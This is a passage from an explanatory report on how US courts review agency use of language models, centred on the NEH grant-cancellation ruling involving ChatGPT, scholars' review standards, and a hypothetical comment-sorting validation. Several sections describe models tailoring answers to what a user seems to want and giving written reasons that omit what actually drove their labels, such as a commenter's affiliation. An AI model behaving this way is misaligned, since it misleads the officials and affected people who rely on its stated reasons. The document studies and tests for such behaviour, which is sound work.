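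McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. Given what courts know about such tools, she wrote, this would "hardly be surprising." The outcome did not depend on this possibility.

The idea is plausible, since experiments have found that models tailor answers to what they can infer about a user. But ChatGPT sometimes answered no, as it did for the West Texas project, and a pattern of requests could have affected its answers only if it had access to the earlier ones. The wording of the question alone may explain many of the odd results. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture, history or some group of people, and McMahon herself noted that descriptions with such general references often received a yes. Asking the same question in neutral terms, with a definition of DEI,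 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She added that lawyers punished for citing cases invented by AI could have offered the same excuse, but that most had accepted their punishment.

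She rejected the argument for several reasons. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. It then copied the rationales word for word into the spreadsheets it used to select grants. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. He had also done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

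McMahon concluded that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of its official actions, they are the government's own "for constitutional purposes". This seems right as a matter of responsibility, because otherwise an agency could avoid constitutional limits by having software do the sorting. It also follows that not knowing how the software works gives an agency little legal protection. But the case's facts were easy, so it is hard to tell how far the principle goes. A court might find it harder to attribute a model's reasoning to an official who had read the applications, rejected many of the model's answers and written separate reasons for the rest.

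### How the prompts came to light

The NEH created all 27 documents in the government's first administrative record. They did not identify the criteria for choosing grants or who had applied them, and they contained no evidence of the keyword searches or ChatGPT. A court reading that record would have seen the staff's review and letters signed by the acting chairman.

In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. It had to include everything the decision-makers had considered "directly or indirectly", including material from outside the NEH. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she relied on evidence, including McDonald's sworn statements, that DOGE staff had been closely involved. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. It withheld another 96 as privileged, but she ordered it to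 release those too.

The plaintiffs also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. ACLS (2026), one of the associations that sued, announced in March that its request for judgment included the documents about ChatGPT and testimony from all four. In her final opinion, McMahon defended the wider search partly by citing the Supreme Court's rule, from the census case, against contrived reasons. She wrote that she could not have determined whether the stated justifications reflected the actual decision without the added material.

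The prompt showed that Fox had not defined DEI and had asked for any connection to it at all. The outputs showed that many of the connections were weak. Only the testimony could show that nobody had read the applications, that McDonald did not know about ChatGPT, and that Fox agreed with its reasons.

Some evidence was probably lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* recounts that McDonald had set messages on the app Signal to delete automatically after a few days, although he expected lawsuits. McMahon denied the plaintiffs' request for sanctions because they had not shown that the loss harmed their case or that anyone had meant to deprive them of evidence.

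An ordinary APA case might never have reached this point, because courts usually presume that the agency's record is complete and seldom let challengers question officials. Here the plaintiffs had constitutional claims, and DOGE's involvement was an obvious sign that the NEH's files were incomplete. If an agency's regular staff had used a chatbot in the same way, there might have been no such sign. The rationales also survived because Fox had pasted them into a spreadsheet. An official who read the answers on a screen and typed up only a list of grants would have left much less to find.

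Under McMahon's reading, the record would include prompts and outputs that shaped a decision, because the decision-makers considered them. This would help future challengers, but other judges need not follow a trial court's ruling, and an agency could still argue that its exchanges with a model are privileged deliberations.

### The appeal and related cases

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She required it to withdraw the notices but did not order it to pay out the money. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

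The free speech ruling has some support elsewhere. In August, Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump asks Supreme Court to let him terminate DEI research grants* that the administration wanted the justices to overturn a decision that ending grants for being "DEI" violated the First Amendment. One of the grants was $1.3 million from the EPA to study how wildfires affect communities of colour. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that the Court turned away a case about grants to University of California researchers, which appears to be the same dispute. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not endorse it, so the Second Circuit can still disagree.

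The Second Circuit could also uphold McMahon's order by agreeing that DOGE had no authority over the grants, without discussing ChatGPT or deciding how the Constitution applies to AI-generated classifications.

### Plans to repeal and write rules with AI

Other plans involve general rules, where the duty to explain applies more directly. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those the law no longer required. A DOGE presentation set a goal of eliminating half of them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules, and a department employee told the newspaper that it had made several errors in reading them. A White House spokesman said nobody had approved a single plan.

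An agency that repeals a rule must normally go through notice and comment and give adequate reasons. In *State Farm*, the government lost because it had not adequately explained why it dropped the requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. Whether a statute requires a rule is a legal question, which judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright*. The tool's output would carry no special weight in court, so the agency would need a legal argument that did not rely on it.

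ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in about a month. Its general counsel told staff that rules did not have to be perfect, only good enough.

The public has more to examine when a rule is drafted this way than the NEH's grant recipients had. The department must publish the proposed rule with its reasons, and commenters can challenge any weak assumption in the text. But unless the department disclosed it, they would not see the prompts or know which reasons came from officials and which from Gemini. A rushed draft could also contain an assumption that no official had consciously made. Under *Small Refiner*, the department would have to justify that assumption if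 it was important enough, even if nobody objected.

### Federal policy on testing and documentation

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general policy on how agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 is dated 3 April 2025, when the last of the NEH notices were going out. It has the strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, the memorandum told agencies to:

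- test the AI before using it, under conditions that reflect the real task;
- write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible harms;
- monitor its performance and train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight, and a way for affected people to appeal where appropriate; and
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers. If an agency cannot inspect a model's code or data, it has to test the model in other ways, for example by sending it queries and observing the outputs. It could run a hint test this way.

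A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers the purchase of language models. It directs agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in their contracts and to obtain basic documentation from the vendor, such as a description of the model and its limits.

Fox's use of ChatGPT would probably not have met the testing requirement. Even a small trial on grants that NEH specialists had already classified would probably have shown that the question, which left its terms undefined, flagged far too many grants. But OMB memoranda are instructions to agencies, and people harmed by an agency's decision generally cannot sue to enforce them. Neither memorandum specifically requires an agency to test whether a model's written reasons reflect what produced its answers.

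## Legal scholars' arguments about what courts should require

The NEH ruling did not settle what the APA requires when an agency relies on a language model. Before the decision, lawyers were trying to work that out from older cases, and many of them wrote for a symposium on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog in early 2026. In the closing post, *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, Dooling and Ascher ask whether agencies must explain how their staff reasoned, or whether plausible reasons for the result are enough. The answer depends on whether a court should examine the official's published reasons, the tool that helped to produce them, or the steps the agency took to check that tool.

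### Judging the published reasons

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect less change in the law than the other scholars do. They argue that nothing in the APA stops an agency from using computers to gather evidence or even recommend a policy. The agency must support the final rule with evidence, answer significant comments and explain its reasons coherently. A court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if the published rule meets those conditions, but it will reject a rule that ignores important evidence or alternatives, no matter who or what drafted it.

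Jones and Ünel add that rulemaking was never as deliberative as the APA implies. Agencies largely finish their rules before they ask for comments, and they often pay contractors to read the comments. Those contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces, and a language model does similar work much faster. Cary Coglianese, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled the contractors' method at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

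The scholars make an exception when something outside the rule suggests that the agency relied too heavily on AI. A judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may rule against it on learning that a model wrote them. They therefore advise agencies to disclose their use of AI and to leave the choice to officials. An agency that picks from three possible standards, after a model has set out the advantages and drawbacks of each, is in a stronger position than one that adopts a model's only proposal without further explanation.

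The main objection is that a rule can look reasonable even if no official thought about it. Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the APA lets agencies act only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented". DOGE's plan for cutting regulations allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Officials who approve text that quickly have hardly considered the matter, even if the text is good.

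Jones and Ünel could reply that courts rarely find out how long an official spent reading, because judges presume that officials acted properly. Their view is therefore a good prediction of what courts will do in most cases, but a weaker account of what the APA requires of agencies. Reviewing the published reasons also works better for some decisions than for others. A trade association that has studied a proposed pollution limit can tell the court what the agency overlooked, but someone who receives a two-sentence refusal of benefits usually cannot.

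### Explaining how the agency chose and tested the model

Ascher and Lewis want courts to examine the tool as well. They rely on the computer-model cases, including *Sierra Club v. Costle*, and conclude that an agency using a language model to make a rule must explain:

- how it chose and developed the model;
- how it prompted the model;
- how it validated the outputs; and
- why it considers the results reliable.

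They argue that the typical errors of language models match the failures listed in *State Farm*. A model that loses track of a long record may miss an important aspect of the problem, and one that invents facts may contradict the evidence. They also mention the rule that disqualifies an official whose mind is "unalterably closed". They know of no challenger who has met that standard, but they think a badly written prompt could make a model unable to accept an objection.

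This position doesn't require a model's written reasoning to be faithful. Suppose an agency uses a model to find the significant objections among thousands of comments. It could compare the model's selection with one that experienced staff made independently. If the model found nearly all the same objections, the agency would have good evidence that it works, even if its stated reasons were unreliable.

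*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests a similar test on comments from past rulemakings. It also proposes that agencies not use a model where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's conclusion that the rule fits every decision. Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) draws much the same lesson from the NEH ruling.

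In *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, Crews raises the most serious objection to extending the older cases. Judges created many of the procedural duties in those cases, and today's judges are more likely to ask whether the statute contains them. His example is *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit required agencies to disclose important factual material before they finish a rule. Before he joined the Supreme Court, Brett Kavanaugh wrote that this duty conflicted with the APA's text and with *Vermont Yankee*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to respect agencies' choices of procedure.

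Crews thinks that *Portland Cement* might cover a forecast that an agency obtained from AI. But he argues that requiring the agency to disclose its prompts would extend the doctrine, and that each extension gives the Supreme Court an opportunity to abolish it. He proposes that courts wait until agencies develop customs for disclosing AI use, and then hold individual agencies to them. The usual 30-day minimum for public comments developed this way, from the advice of a federal body that studies agency procedure. Dooling and Ascher ask what would protect people in the meantime, and what would happen if overstretched agencies settled on bad customs.

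Crews's objection is strongest against a duty to publish prompts before the comment period. A duty to justify the method in the final rule is less vulnerable because it follows from the statutory ban on arbitrary and capricious action. So a court could still strike down a rule if the agency never explained why it trusted a model's summary of the evidence. But commenters who first saw the method in the final rule couldn't dispute it beforehand, which was Public Citizen's complaint about the model of truck drivers' crash risk.

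### Requiring the model's actual reasons

Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, asks for more than validation. An agency's AI tool would have to do three things reasonably well:

1. use the available evidence accurately, with no more bias than a human decision-maker;
2. explain its decisions in enough detail that a person or another model could, at least in theory, replicate them; and
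3. give explanations that match the process it actually followed.

Ping bases the third requirement on *Chenery*, which bars justifications supplied afterwards, and concludes that chain of thought is not yet good enough to meet it. Models that reason step by step can show confirmation bias, and they sometimes change direction at the last step. Writing out the steps also raises a model's confidence, which makes invented facts harder to detect with methods that look for internal signs of doubt. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and a plausible explanation can make this worse.

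Ping mostly discusses prompting a model to show its steps, whereas developers now train models to reason at length. But a recent experiment on legal questions supports the same doubt. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of each case the same and replaced the legal authority, such as a statute or precedent, with an unrelated one. They then used the internal activity of seven open-weight models to see whether the verdict changed.

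When the models had to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 67 to 100% of responses. Swapping the authority changed the verdict much less consistently:

| Questions | Verdicts that changed with the authority |
|---|---|
| CaseHOLD, on court rulings | 0 to 22% |
| European Court of Human Rights and US Supreme Court cases | 30 to 77% |
| ContractNLI, on contracts | 43 to 50% |

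An unchanged verdict suggests that the cited law did little to produce it, which an official who checked only that the citation was correct would miss. The verdict may still be right, since the facts might lead to the same result under either authority.

The legal basis for Ping's third requirement is weaker than the evidence about the models, because *Chenery* does not require an agency to prove that its stated reasons caused its decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) also cites psychological research which found that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments. A court that insisted on faithful reasoning from a model would therefore be asking for something that officials often cannot provide.

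Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that courts tolerate opaque human reasoning because government cannot do without people, though it can do without AI. He adds that officials swear an oath, whistleblower protections let staff speak candidly, and freedom of information laws discourage misrepresentation, but none of these restrains a language model. These are good reasons to hold models to a stricter standard, but an agency might meet that standard by testing what a model does, without relying on its written reasoning.

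### Improper factors in the training data

Salem is mainly concerned with what a model learned before the agency bought it. Under *State Farm*, agencies may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. Language models learn partly from forums and comment sections, which contain racist remarks and other material that officials could not lawfully consider. A federal audit found that more than half of the agencies it examined mainly bought their generative AI, and vendors' licences often keep the training data secret. Salem concludes that an agency relying on such a model is in some respect considering the improper factors too.

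That conclusion goes too far. Officials have also read prejudiced remarks, and courts do not assume that everything a person has read affected a decision. Racist text in the training data does not show that race influenced a particular answer. Salem could reply that the agency still cannot rule out that influence, because it cannot inspect the data or the weight the model gives each factor.

An agency could partly solve this problem without the vendor's data by changing only the applicant's apparent race in a sample of files, running each version many times and comparing the results. A difference would reveal an improper influence even if the written reasons never mentioned race. Like a hint test, though, this method cannot detect the influence of factors that nobody thought to vary.

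### Adjusting scrutiny to the task

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would not apply one standard to every use. They propose three factors for courts to weigh together:

- **The breadth of the statute.** Courts should look harder when Congress left the agency difficult value judgments, such as whether selling a tobacco product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". They can look less closely when Congress has already made most of the choices.
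- **The task.** Finding facts and their sources for an expert raises fewer concerns than drafting a rule or analysing its effects.
- **The stakes.** Uses that affect people's rights or safety need closer review.

They acknowledge that the first factor seems to reverse normal practice, since courts usually defer more to an agency with broad authority. They answer that broad authority brings a duty to take greater care when using AI. This fits Frankfurter's explanation in *Chenery* that Congress entrusted the policy judgment to the agency. If a model made the judgment and officials merely accepted it, there is no agency judgment to defer to. But a court would need to know how much the model contributed, and the three factors include no method for finding out.

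In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese argues that the important question is whether anyone can validate an AI tool's answers. If the task is specific and repeatable, an agency can do this by comparing the results with real outcomes or human decisions. If the tool performs better than people, Coglianese thinks the agency can justify using it and would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately refused to.

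A general-purpose model's advice on a single policy choice has no comparable success rate. Coglianese reports that ChatGPT will recommend lowering the national ozone standard from 70 to 60 parts per billion and give plausible reasons. But the EPA essentially sets one national standard for each pollutant, so it cannot count how often such recommendations are right. It would have to compare the likely effects of different limits, as it does now. Even a perfectly faithful account of how ChatGPT arrived at 60 would not replace that analysis.

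Coglianese's test makes most sense when applied to the task rather than the type of software, because a general-purpose model can also do repeatable work. He accepts this when he says that such tools might help to sift public comments. A model with high average accuracy can still make serious mistakes. If it sorts 95% of 10,000 comments correctly, the 500 it gets wrong might include the few technical objections that the agency is legally required to answer. The agency would therefore need to measure errors on important comments separately.

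### Reviewing a model after the rule takes effect

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, questions whether testing a model before adopting a rule is enough. It concerns machine learning generally and uses three invented examples:

- The SEC's model finds that companies making a certain kind of loan often break the rules. The agency confirms this from its enforcement history and requires those companies to disclose more.
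- The Food and Drug Administration's model predicts that drugs with three particular features will harm children. Nobody can explain the pattern or confirm it from past data, but the model did well in earlier tests, so the agency requires more testing of those drugs.
- The Social Security Administration's model approves strong disability claims and moves weak ones to a slower queue.

Some scholars, including Coglianese, argue that an agency can defend rules like the last two with "second-order" evidence about how it designed, trained and tested the model. The note agrees that this would probably satisfy the APA formally, but argues that a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. For example, the benefits model might start delaying only claims from people named Daniel. A human official would realise something had gone wrong, but the model could not.

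The note's proposals amount to a test with three parts:

1. If the agency can confirm and justify the finding without the model, courts should review the rule as usual.
2. If it cannot, it must supply second-order evidence. Courts should not give extra deference merely because the tool is technical. The usual reasons for that deference are that the agency is working within its own expertise and facing real scientific uncertainty, and one or both may be missing.
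3. After the rule takes effect, the agency should report regularly on the model's errors and unusual results, and people should be able to challenge its continued use.

The second part would matter for the drug rule, because the Food and Drug Administration knows a great deal about drugs but not necessarily about designing machine-learning models. The third would address the problem that courts normally judge a rule on the record as it stood when the agency made the rule. A language model's parameters do not ordinarily change as people use it, but vendors replace old versions, and an agency's tests of the old version may not apply to the new one.

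Current law offers few ways to enforce the third part, as the note acknowledges. Congress is unlikely to pass the necessary statute. A commenter could ask the agency to promise annual reports, but the agency might refuse because of the burden, or promise very little. Anyone may also petition an agency to repeal a rule, but courts are extremely deferential when they review a refusal.

### Audits in place of explanations

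Caputo argues that courts should stop asking agencies to translate a model's output into conventional reasons, because such translations invite post hoc rationalisation and prove only that the agency can "tell a good story". Under his alternative, "deference to audit", the agency would test its system against set standards and have independent auditors verify the results. A court would then presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy in general.

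The agency would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record. The dossier would describe the system's role, its data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, later changes and anything the vendor refused to disclose. It would also record whether officials use their power to overrule the system. More important uses would need more documentation. If an update materially changed the results or the factors behind them, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect. Internal units, the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and possibly a central office would share the auditing.

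Written reasons would be a small part of this file. The agency would list the explanations its system can produce and their known limitations. Caputo also wants claims about what drove a decision tested against the system's behaviour in similar cases, much as researchers do when they change one fact in a prompt. An audit could thus measure whether the system's explanations are faithful without assuming that they are.

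Caputo anticipates the complaint that this would add paperwork to a government already slowed by procedure. He replies that agencies could reuse one audit for many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the two grow at the same rate, he writes, his proposal fails. Agencies would have to try the proposal to learn how quickly the cost grows.

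Another problem is that an audit mainly shows how a system performs overall. Good average performance doesn't help a disabled person whose care budget is too low, as the Idaho case showed, and due process entitles her to reasons she can contest. Caputo himself wants agencies to use AI to write individual explanations for people refused benefits, and says the explanations should reflect the actual reasons for the decision. Audits could therefore replace explanations when a court reviews the tool, but not when a person needs to know why she lost her benefits.

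Crews's objection also applies here, since the APA mentions neither dossiers nor audits. Judges would probably need Congress to create the presumption, or at least need an authoritative standard for judging an audit.

### What a court should review

The proposals differ in how much they depend on faithful written reasoning:

| Position | What the court mainly reviews | Need for faithful written reasoning |
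|---|---|---|
| Jones and Ünel | The official's published reasons | None, if those reasons hold up independently |
| Ascher and Lewis | The tool, and whether officials deliberated | None, if the agency can validate the outputs another way |
| Ping | The model's explanation of its own decision | Essential |
| Salem | The factors that influenced the model | High, unless tests can identify those factors |
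| Orbea and Froude | The official's reasons, and the tool more closely as its role grows | Greater when the model does the reasoning |
| Coglianese | Validation of repeatable tasks; the agency's own analysis of policy choices | None |
| *Machine Rulemaking* | The tool's design and later performance | None |
| Caputo | The process of checking the tool | None for the audit, but needed in explanations to individuals |

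Only Ping's position depends outright on a model's ability to report its own reasoning faithfully. Under the others, unfaithful reasoning can be acceptable because something else supports the decision, such as an official's independent analysis, a validation study or an audit. If an agency relies on the model's text alone, the faithfulness of that text matters under every position.

Several of the positions are also compatible. A court could review an official's reasons if she examined the evidence herself, and review the tool if she relied on its answer. The positions are harder to reconcile on who must reveal which of these happened. Jones and Ünel encourage agencies to disclose their use of AI, but expect courts to investigate it only when something outside the rule arouses suspicion. Ascher and Lewis would require the agency to explain its use of the model from the start, and Caputo would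 put the evidence in the record before anyone sued.

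## One agency use of a language model tested against each demand

A worked example makes the scholars' proposals easier to judge. The agency in this example, its rule and its figures are hypothetical, except for figures credited to a named study.

Suppose an agency proposes to limit how much of a solvent factories can release into the air, and receives 10,000 public comments. It must answer the significant objections, such as evidence that no available filter can meet the limit, but it has too few staff to study every comment. A language model reads each comment, marks it "yes" or "no" for whether it raises a significant objection, and writes a one-sentence reason. Staff then read the comments marked "yes" and write the responses. The EPA tells commenters that it may use AI similarly, to identify substantive comments and sort their arguments by topic, while people draft the responses.

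### How many objections the model finds

Experts read a random 400 of the comments without seeing the model's answers. They find a significant objection in 80, and the model had answered yes to 72 of those:

detection rate = 72 / 80 = 90%

Another random sample would have given a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that fit this result. Here p is 0.9, n is 80, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

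(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.81 to 0.95

The true rate is therefore probably between 81% and 95%. The interval is this wide because the sample contained only 80 objections. To narrow it to about three points either way, the experts would have to read about 1,900 comments. A fifth of the sampled comments raised an objection, which suggests about 2,000 objections in the full set. The model probably missed about 200 of them, though the sample is consistent with anything from 100 to 390.

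The agency also has to count false alarms, because a model that flagged every comment would find every objection. In *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process*, Parker, Miracle and colleagues (2024) trained a model to pick out the sentences in letters about environmental reviews that made a comment. It correctly classified 91% of the sentences that made a comment, but only 17% of those that did not. Suppose the solvent agency's model wrongly flags 40 of the other 320 comments in the sample. It would then flag about 2,800 of the 10,000 comments, and nobody would read the other 7,200.

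This test compares only the model's answers with the experts', so the result would be the same if the model's chain of thought were false or missing.

Researchers who use language models to label texts validate them in the same way. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science. Its performance varied so much that they recommend checking it against human labels for every new task. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, did this for comments on EPA rules. In 100 cases, they judged whether a comment addressed a particular requirement, without seeing the model's answer. Agreement between their judgments and the model's had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same kind of audit showed that another part of their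 system, which measured how similar texts were, could not distinguish changes in wording from changes in substance.

A language model that does well on an easy task may do poorly on a harder one. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a food-benefit rule. The models were 91 to 96% accurate at judging whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, but 41 to 70% accurate at sorting comments into 17 themes defined by experts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool for the easier task of judging support or opposition, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

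The closest published figure to the hypothetical 90% is in *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). Its system, which includes a language model, recovered 88% of about 1,200 known links between comments and official responses in the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality proceeding. But those links came from comments the commission had cited, so the result cannot show whether the system would find an objection the commission overlooked.

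The experts may also disagree about what is significant. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model and an expert agreed on one difficult label with a kappa of 0.52, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.54. At least two experts should therefore label the agency's sample independently. If there are several, the agency can use the alternative annotator test, which *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies. The test leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining experts about as well as the omitted expert did. Passing the test means little if the experts barely agree with each other.

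The agency should also fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding comments to the sample until the rate looks good, the usual confidence interval is no longer valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method that remains valid when people stop early or add more checks. The method estimates averages, such as the share of comments that object, but does not find the missed comments.

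### Changing only the affiliation

The detection rate does not show what the model's answers depend on. To find out whether the commenter's identity matters, the agency copies the 400 comments and changes only the affiliation, for instance from a trade association to a private resident. It runs both sets through the model, and then runs the original set again:

- With a different affiliation, 24 labels change, or 6%.
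- With the same prompt, 4 labels change, or 1%.

The difference is too large to be chance. It suggests that the labels on about 5% of the comments, or some 500 of the 10,000, depend on the affiliation. If most of the changes go against private residents, the agency is more likely to overlook their objections than identical ones from a trade association.

The model's written reasons mention the affiliation in only 6 of the 24 cases. In the other 18, the model might write that the association "challenges the cost estimate" and that the resident "offers a general opinion", although their comments have the same text. About 4 of the 24 labels would probably have changed anyway, so affiliation probably made the difference in at least 14 of those 18. An official reading the reasons would see a plausible sentence about the content each time, and would have no second version of the comment to compare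 it with.

The agency also needs to make a trivial edit to each comment as a control. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that changing a patient's gender altered a model's answers to medical questions, but harmlessly rewording one sentence altered them almost as often, around 15% of the time. If the trivial edits also change about 24 labels, the model is sensitive to small edits in general, which is a reliability problem and not evidence of bias.

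Experiments on real comments suggest the concern is realistic. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, had eight models summarise 182 comments, varying only the name and occupation attached to each. All eight preserved less of the meaning when a comment was attributed to a street vendor than when it was attributed to a financial analyst. The average difference was about 1%, but in one extreme case a model summarised a comment in detail, then wrote that the commenter had provided no further substantive feedback when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor. Gender had no effect, and race had no consistent effect.

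The agency could hide the affiliation from the model, but that takes more than deleting a field on a form, because people also describe themselves in the text. Kim and colleagues removed such details automatically and then corrected the results by hand. Sometimes the identity also matters, as when the only maker of a filter says it cannot meet demand for it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a system that looks for influences on a model's decisions that nobody thought to test. It proposes its own candidates, changes the input to test them, and reports those that shift decisions without appearing in the chain of thought. It found known effects of gender and race, and new effects of features such as the formality of the writing. Every model in the study was influenced by something its reasoning did not mention.

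### The six demands

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that explaining a model is not enough, because problems often begin outside it, in its purpose or in the assumptions of the people who set it up. The paper recommends keeping records at every stage. Here, the agency's definition of a significant objection could matter more than anything inside the model.

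The agency could largely meet the demand for **disclosed assumptions** by publishing a method statement with the proposed rule. The statement would give the definition, the prompt, the model version and the information the model receives about each commenter. It could not include the test on the 400 comments, because people would not have written them yet. The agency could instead publish a trial on comments from an earlier rule, and later let people look up how the model labelled their own comments.

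The agency's most important assumption is that the unread comments contain no objection that is missing from the flagged ones. Under *Small Refiner*, the agency must justify this assumption even if nobody challenges it. The model would miss an objection that appears in a single comment one time in ten. If its misses were independent, it would miss an objection that appears in three comments only one time in a thousand, but they are unlikely to be independent, since the model may fail on the same difficult argument each time. Staff could reduce the risk by grouping similar unflagged comments and reading one from each group.

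The agency provides its **analytic defence** in the document that responds to comments. If a trade association says the definition is too narrow, the agency can rerun the model with the association's definition, as the EPA reran its power industry model for the Sierra Club. The agency cannot yet defend the affiliation effect. Saying that it still believes in the model would repeat the EPA's mistake in the MDI case. It would do better to run every comment with and without the affiliation and have staff read any that gets a yes in either run.

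The **validation** report meets the demand when the comments are taken as a whole, but perhaps not for particular kinds of comment. Suppose 10 of the 80 objections were in attachments, and the model caught 6 of them. The detection rate would be 60% for attachments, with an interval of 31% to 83%, and 94% for the rest. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) advises validating such subsets separately. Attachments are common. Fan and Yao found that 57% of comments to the EPA between 2010 and 2022 consisted only of an attachment.

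**Fit** is unusually easy to show because the test sample came from the same comments that the model sorts. A memo on the model's intended use would be enough, as long as it states when the test results stop applying. The results would not cover a later wave of different comments, or comments on next year's pesticide rule. Performance can differ even between similar documents. Parker and colleagues found that several models handled one short letter well, but every available model failed on another that looked much like it, returning email headers and contact details instead of comments.

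To meet the demand for **stated limits**, the final rule would report the detection rate and its interval, the 200 or so missed objections, and the affiliation effect. Public descriptions of real systems can be much less detailed. The Department of Health and Human Services used a language model to tag comments on a rule for Head Start, a preschool programme, and to draft summaries. The department's inventory entry for the system, *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, lists evaluation data and performance metrics as "N/A", but the department published lessons from the project elsewhere.

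Admitting to 200 missed objections would probably not defeat the rule by itself, because a challenger would still have to identify an important objection that the agency left unanswered. But if the challenger found one, a good validation report would do little to protect the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put a rule on hold over one inadequately answered comment.

**Agency responsibility** is only partly met. Officials read the flagged comments and sign the responses, and the agency can document this with a reading log. Officials don't read the other 7,200 comments, so the model's "no" is in practice the final decision on them. Ascher and Lewis cite a D.C. Circuit warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. A selection that depends on who wrote a comment might be skewed in this sense, although the rule's scope is unclear.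 The agency would be in a stronger position if officials also read a sample of the unflagged comments and recorded what they found.

### If the vendor changes the model or withholds its reasoning

Suppose the vendor replaces the model after it has labelled 6,000 comments. The 90% rate applies to the old version, so the agency has no validation for the other 4,000. Its method statement, defence and stated limits also describe the old version. The experts' labels do not depend on the model, so the agency can run the new version on the same 400 comments and calculate a new rate within hours. It needs a fresh sample only if it has adjusted the prompt to do well on those 400.

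If the vendor retires the old version, nobody can repeat the affiliation test on it. Kim and colleagues had to replace one of their eight models when its developer withdrew it during the study, and Najera and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the versions they tested. A lawsuit over a rule may continue after the model is withdrawn, so the agency should save every prompt, setting and output, and either secure continued access in its contract or use an open-weight model and keep a copy.

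Even with a copy, a challenger could not reproduce the sorting exactly. In the agency's test, 1% of labels changed on a second run. At that rate, about 100 of the 10,000 would change. The saved outputs are the only evidence of which comments staff received. Brandes would accept the record of a decision that nobody can rerun, provided the record says so and explains why. That disclosure would be honest, but it would not tell a commenter whether her affiliation counted against her.

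Withheld reasoning matters much less for this task. The detection rate, the false alarms and the affiliation test all depend on the labels, which the agency has. Without the reasoning, the agency would lose some clues about why the model overlooks certain comments, but it could partly replace them by reading those comments.

### When an official adopts reasons that the model drafted

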